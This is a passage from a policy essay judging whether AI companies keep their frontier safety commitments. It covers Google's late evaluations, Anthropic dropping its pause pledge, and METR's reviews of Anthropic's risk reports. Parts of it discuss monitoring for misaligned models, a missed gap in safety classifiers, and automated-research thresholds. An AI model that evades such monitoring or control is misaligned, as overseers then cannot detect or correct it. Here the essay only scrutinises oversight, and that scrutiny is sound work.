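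Google promises in its framework to run a new evaluation when an update materially improves performance. When asked about this, Google first pointed to its tests of the older model, and later added that it had done further tests and that the model was safe to launch. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google announced a week later with its own safety report. If Google did the tests on time and published them late, that suggests poor transparency more than a willingness to release something dangerous. The promise to publish is meant to let outsiders check this, and they currently can't.

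### Weakened promises

Changing a framework openly isn't a breach, since the Seoul commitments allow it. But a change can show what a company is willing to sacrifice to keep its commitments. Anthropic, for example, dropped its promise to pause. In explaining why, Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead."

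These explanations may be completely honest, and they suggest that Anthropic believed the original promise. But in them Anthropic also admits that it was no longer willing to pause alone. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. A company that openly abandons a promise before breaking it is more trustworthy than one that breaks it in secret, but the public loses the protection either way.

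Anthropic is not unusual in this. The expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded it highest of nine companies, with a B- for its safety framework, but gave no company more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers risks to humanity's survival. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. When all the leading companies do the same thing, we can infer little from it about which of them is more sincere, but we have a reason to start with a higher estimate of insincerity for all of them.

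Some revisions have made the commitments stricter. In April 2026 Google added earlier thresholds for "significant but not severe" harm and strengthened its security against insiders, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a researcher at the think tank GovAI. Google didn't issue a press release, so publicity can't have been its main motive.

Google also kept a single framework, while Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate ones to comply with the law. Gallagher describes Anthropic's legal version as much thinner than its voluntary policy, with no binding safeguards. The choice is informative because California had just made it possible to punish a company for breaking its published framework, and Anthropic put its detailed promises in a document the law didn't cover. Amodei says the company needed the flexibility, and most lawyers would advise a client to promise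 as little as possible when fines are involved. Google may have risked less by keeping one document, because its framework leaves so much to internal judgment.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has let outsiders examine its frontier safety work more closely than most companies have, with mixed results. In a 186-page risk report published in August 2026, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers (software that screens for dangerous material) that it had previously missed, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap is evidence about Anthropic's competence, but disclosing it is evidence of openness, since outsiders might never have found out.

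In METR's later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

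Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review and did neither. That counts slightly in its favor, but only slightly, because a veto would also have looked bad. The finding is better evidence about the promise than about Anthropic's motives. If limited abilities keep the risk low, Anthropic's willingness to stop hasn't yet been tested under the hardest conditions.

That test may be getting closer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic explains in its own *Risk Report* (2026) that it had updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous report. A company might revise a threshold at this point because it now understands the risk better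 or because the old threshold was about to become burdensome, and we can't tell which from the change alone.

METR had access to much more information for this second review. But METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. This is plausible, and it is the conflict between openness and security that CSET describes. But the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgment.

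Anthropic has also given six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw the access at any time. An arrangement that a company can cancel is weaker evidence of sincerity than one it can't. Still, canceling it would be embarrassing, and no law required Anthropic to give the evaluators access.

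### What people have argued

Few people have argued directly about whether neglecting ordinary products shows that frontier promises are insincere. Adler makes the clearest case that it matters, in an essay first published in the *New York Times* and reprinted by DT Next as *Moral hazard*. Adler led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, when the team found that a customer's role-playing game was using OpenAI's software to generate sexual stories, some involving children. Adler argues that if the public is to trust AI companies with far more powerful technology, "they must demonstrate they are trustworthy in managing risks today."

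Adler's argument is about the burden of proof, and it holds up even if an out-of-scope gap is weak evidence of insincerity. Adler needs to show only that OpenAI hasn't yet earned trust, not that it is insincere. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that OpenAI was insincere, and who raises that to 53 percent because of the gap, has learned little from it but still has no good reason to rely on the company's word.

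Critics of Meta go further. In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (2025), Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji of the privacy group EPIC argue that Meta does not, citing its plan to automate its risk reviews. Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Is Out of Ideas* (2025) predicts that Meta's pursuit of superintelligence will start badly and get worse, based on the company's cuts to its trust and safety teams. In *Why I don't trust Mark Zuckerberg and his "AI future for everyone"*, Bernoff compares what Zuckerberg says about empowering people with what he said about community while Meta was deploying divisive algorithms.

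Bernoff's comparison is the most relevant of these to sincerity because it covers similar promises by the same executive. None of the three accounts for how many sincere companies would have a similar record. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* has more direct evidence, contrasting Zuckerberg's call for a "balance of power" in AI with the tens of millions of dollars Meta has spent to defeat candidates who favor regulating AI.

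The Center for Humane Technology's *OpenAI's plans for "erotica" proves why trust isn't enough* supports Adler but blames competition more than any one company. If that is right, product failures are evidence of pressure on the whole industry, but very weak evidence of which companies are sincere, since better managers at OpenAI would face the same rivals. The group therefore wants laws, which would protect people whatever the companies' motives.

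No prominent figure seems to have published a full defense of the opposite view, that a company's neglect of its feed is little evidence of whether its bioweapons promise is sincere. The companies defend their products and their frameworks separately. Amodei comes closest, arguing that people should judge Anthropic by what it has given up, but Anthropic has no feed. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford calls voluntary commitments a better place to start than people might think, but expects stronger measures to be necessary soon.

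The best case for that view combines the frameworks' explicit scope with Raghunandan's finding that corporate misconduct depends more on incentives than on a general culture of carelessness. Meta earns money when a teenager keeps scrolling, but it earns nothing and could lose a great deal when someone builds a weapon with its AI. On this view, Meta has a strong reason to keep its frontier promise even if it has treated teenagers badly.

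That argument works well for a safeguard that costs little, such as a filter for questions about pathogens. It works less well for paragraph IV, because withholding a finished model could cost billions of dollars while the danger was still uncertain. The incentives would then be much closer to those for the feed.
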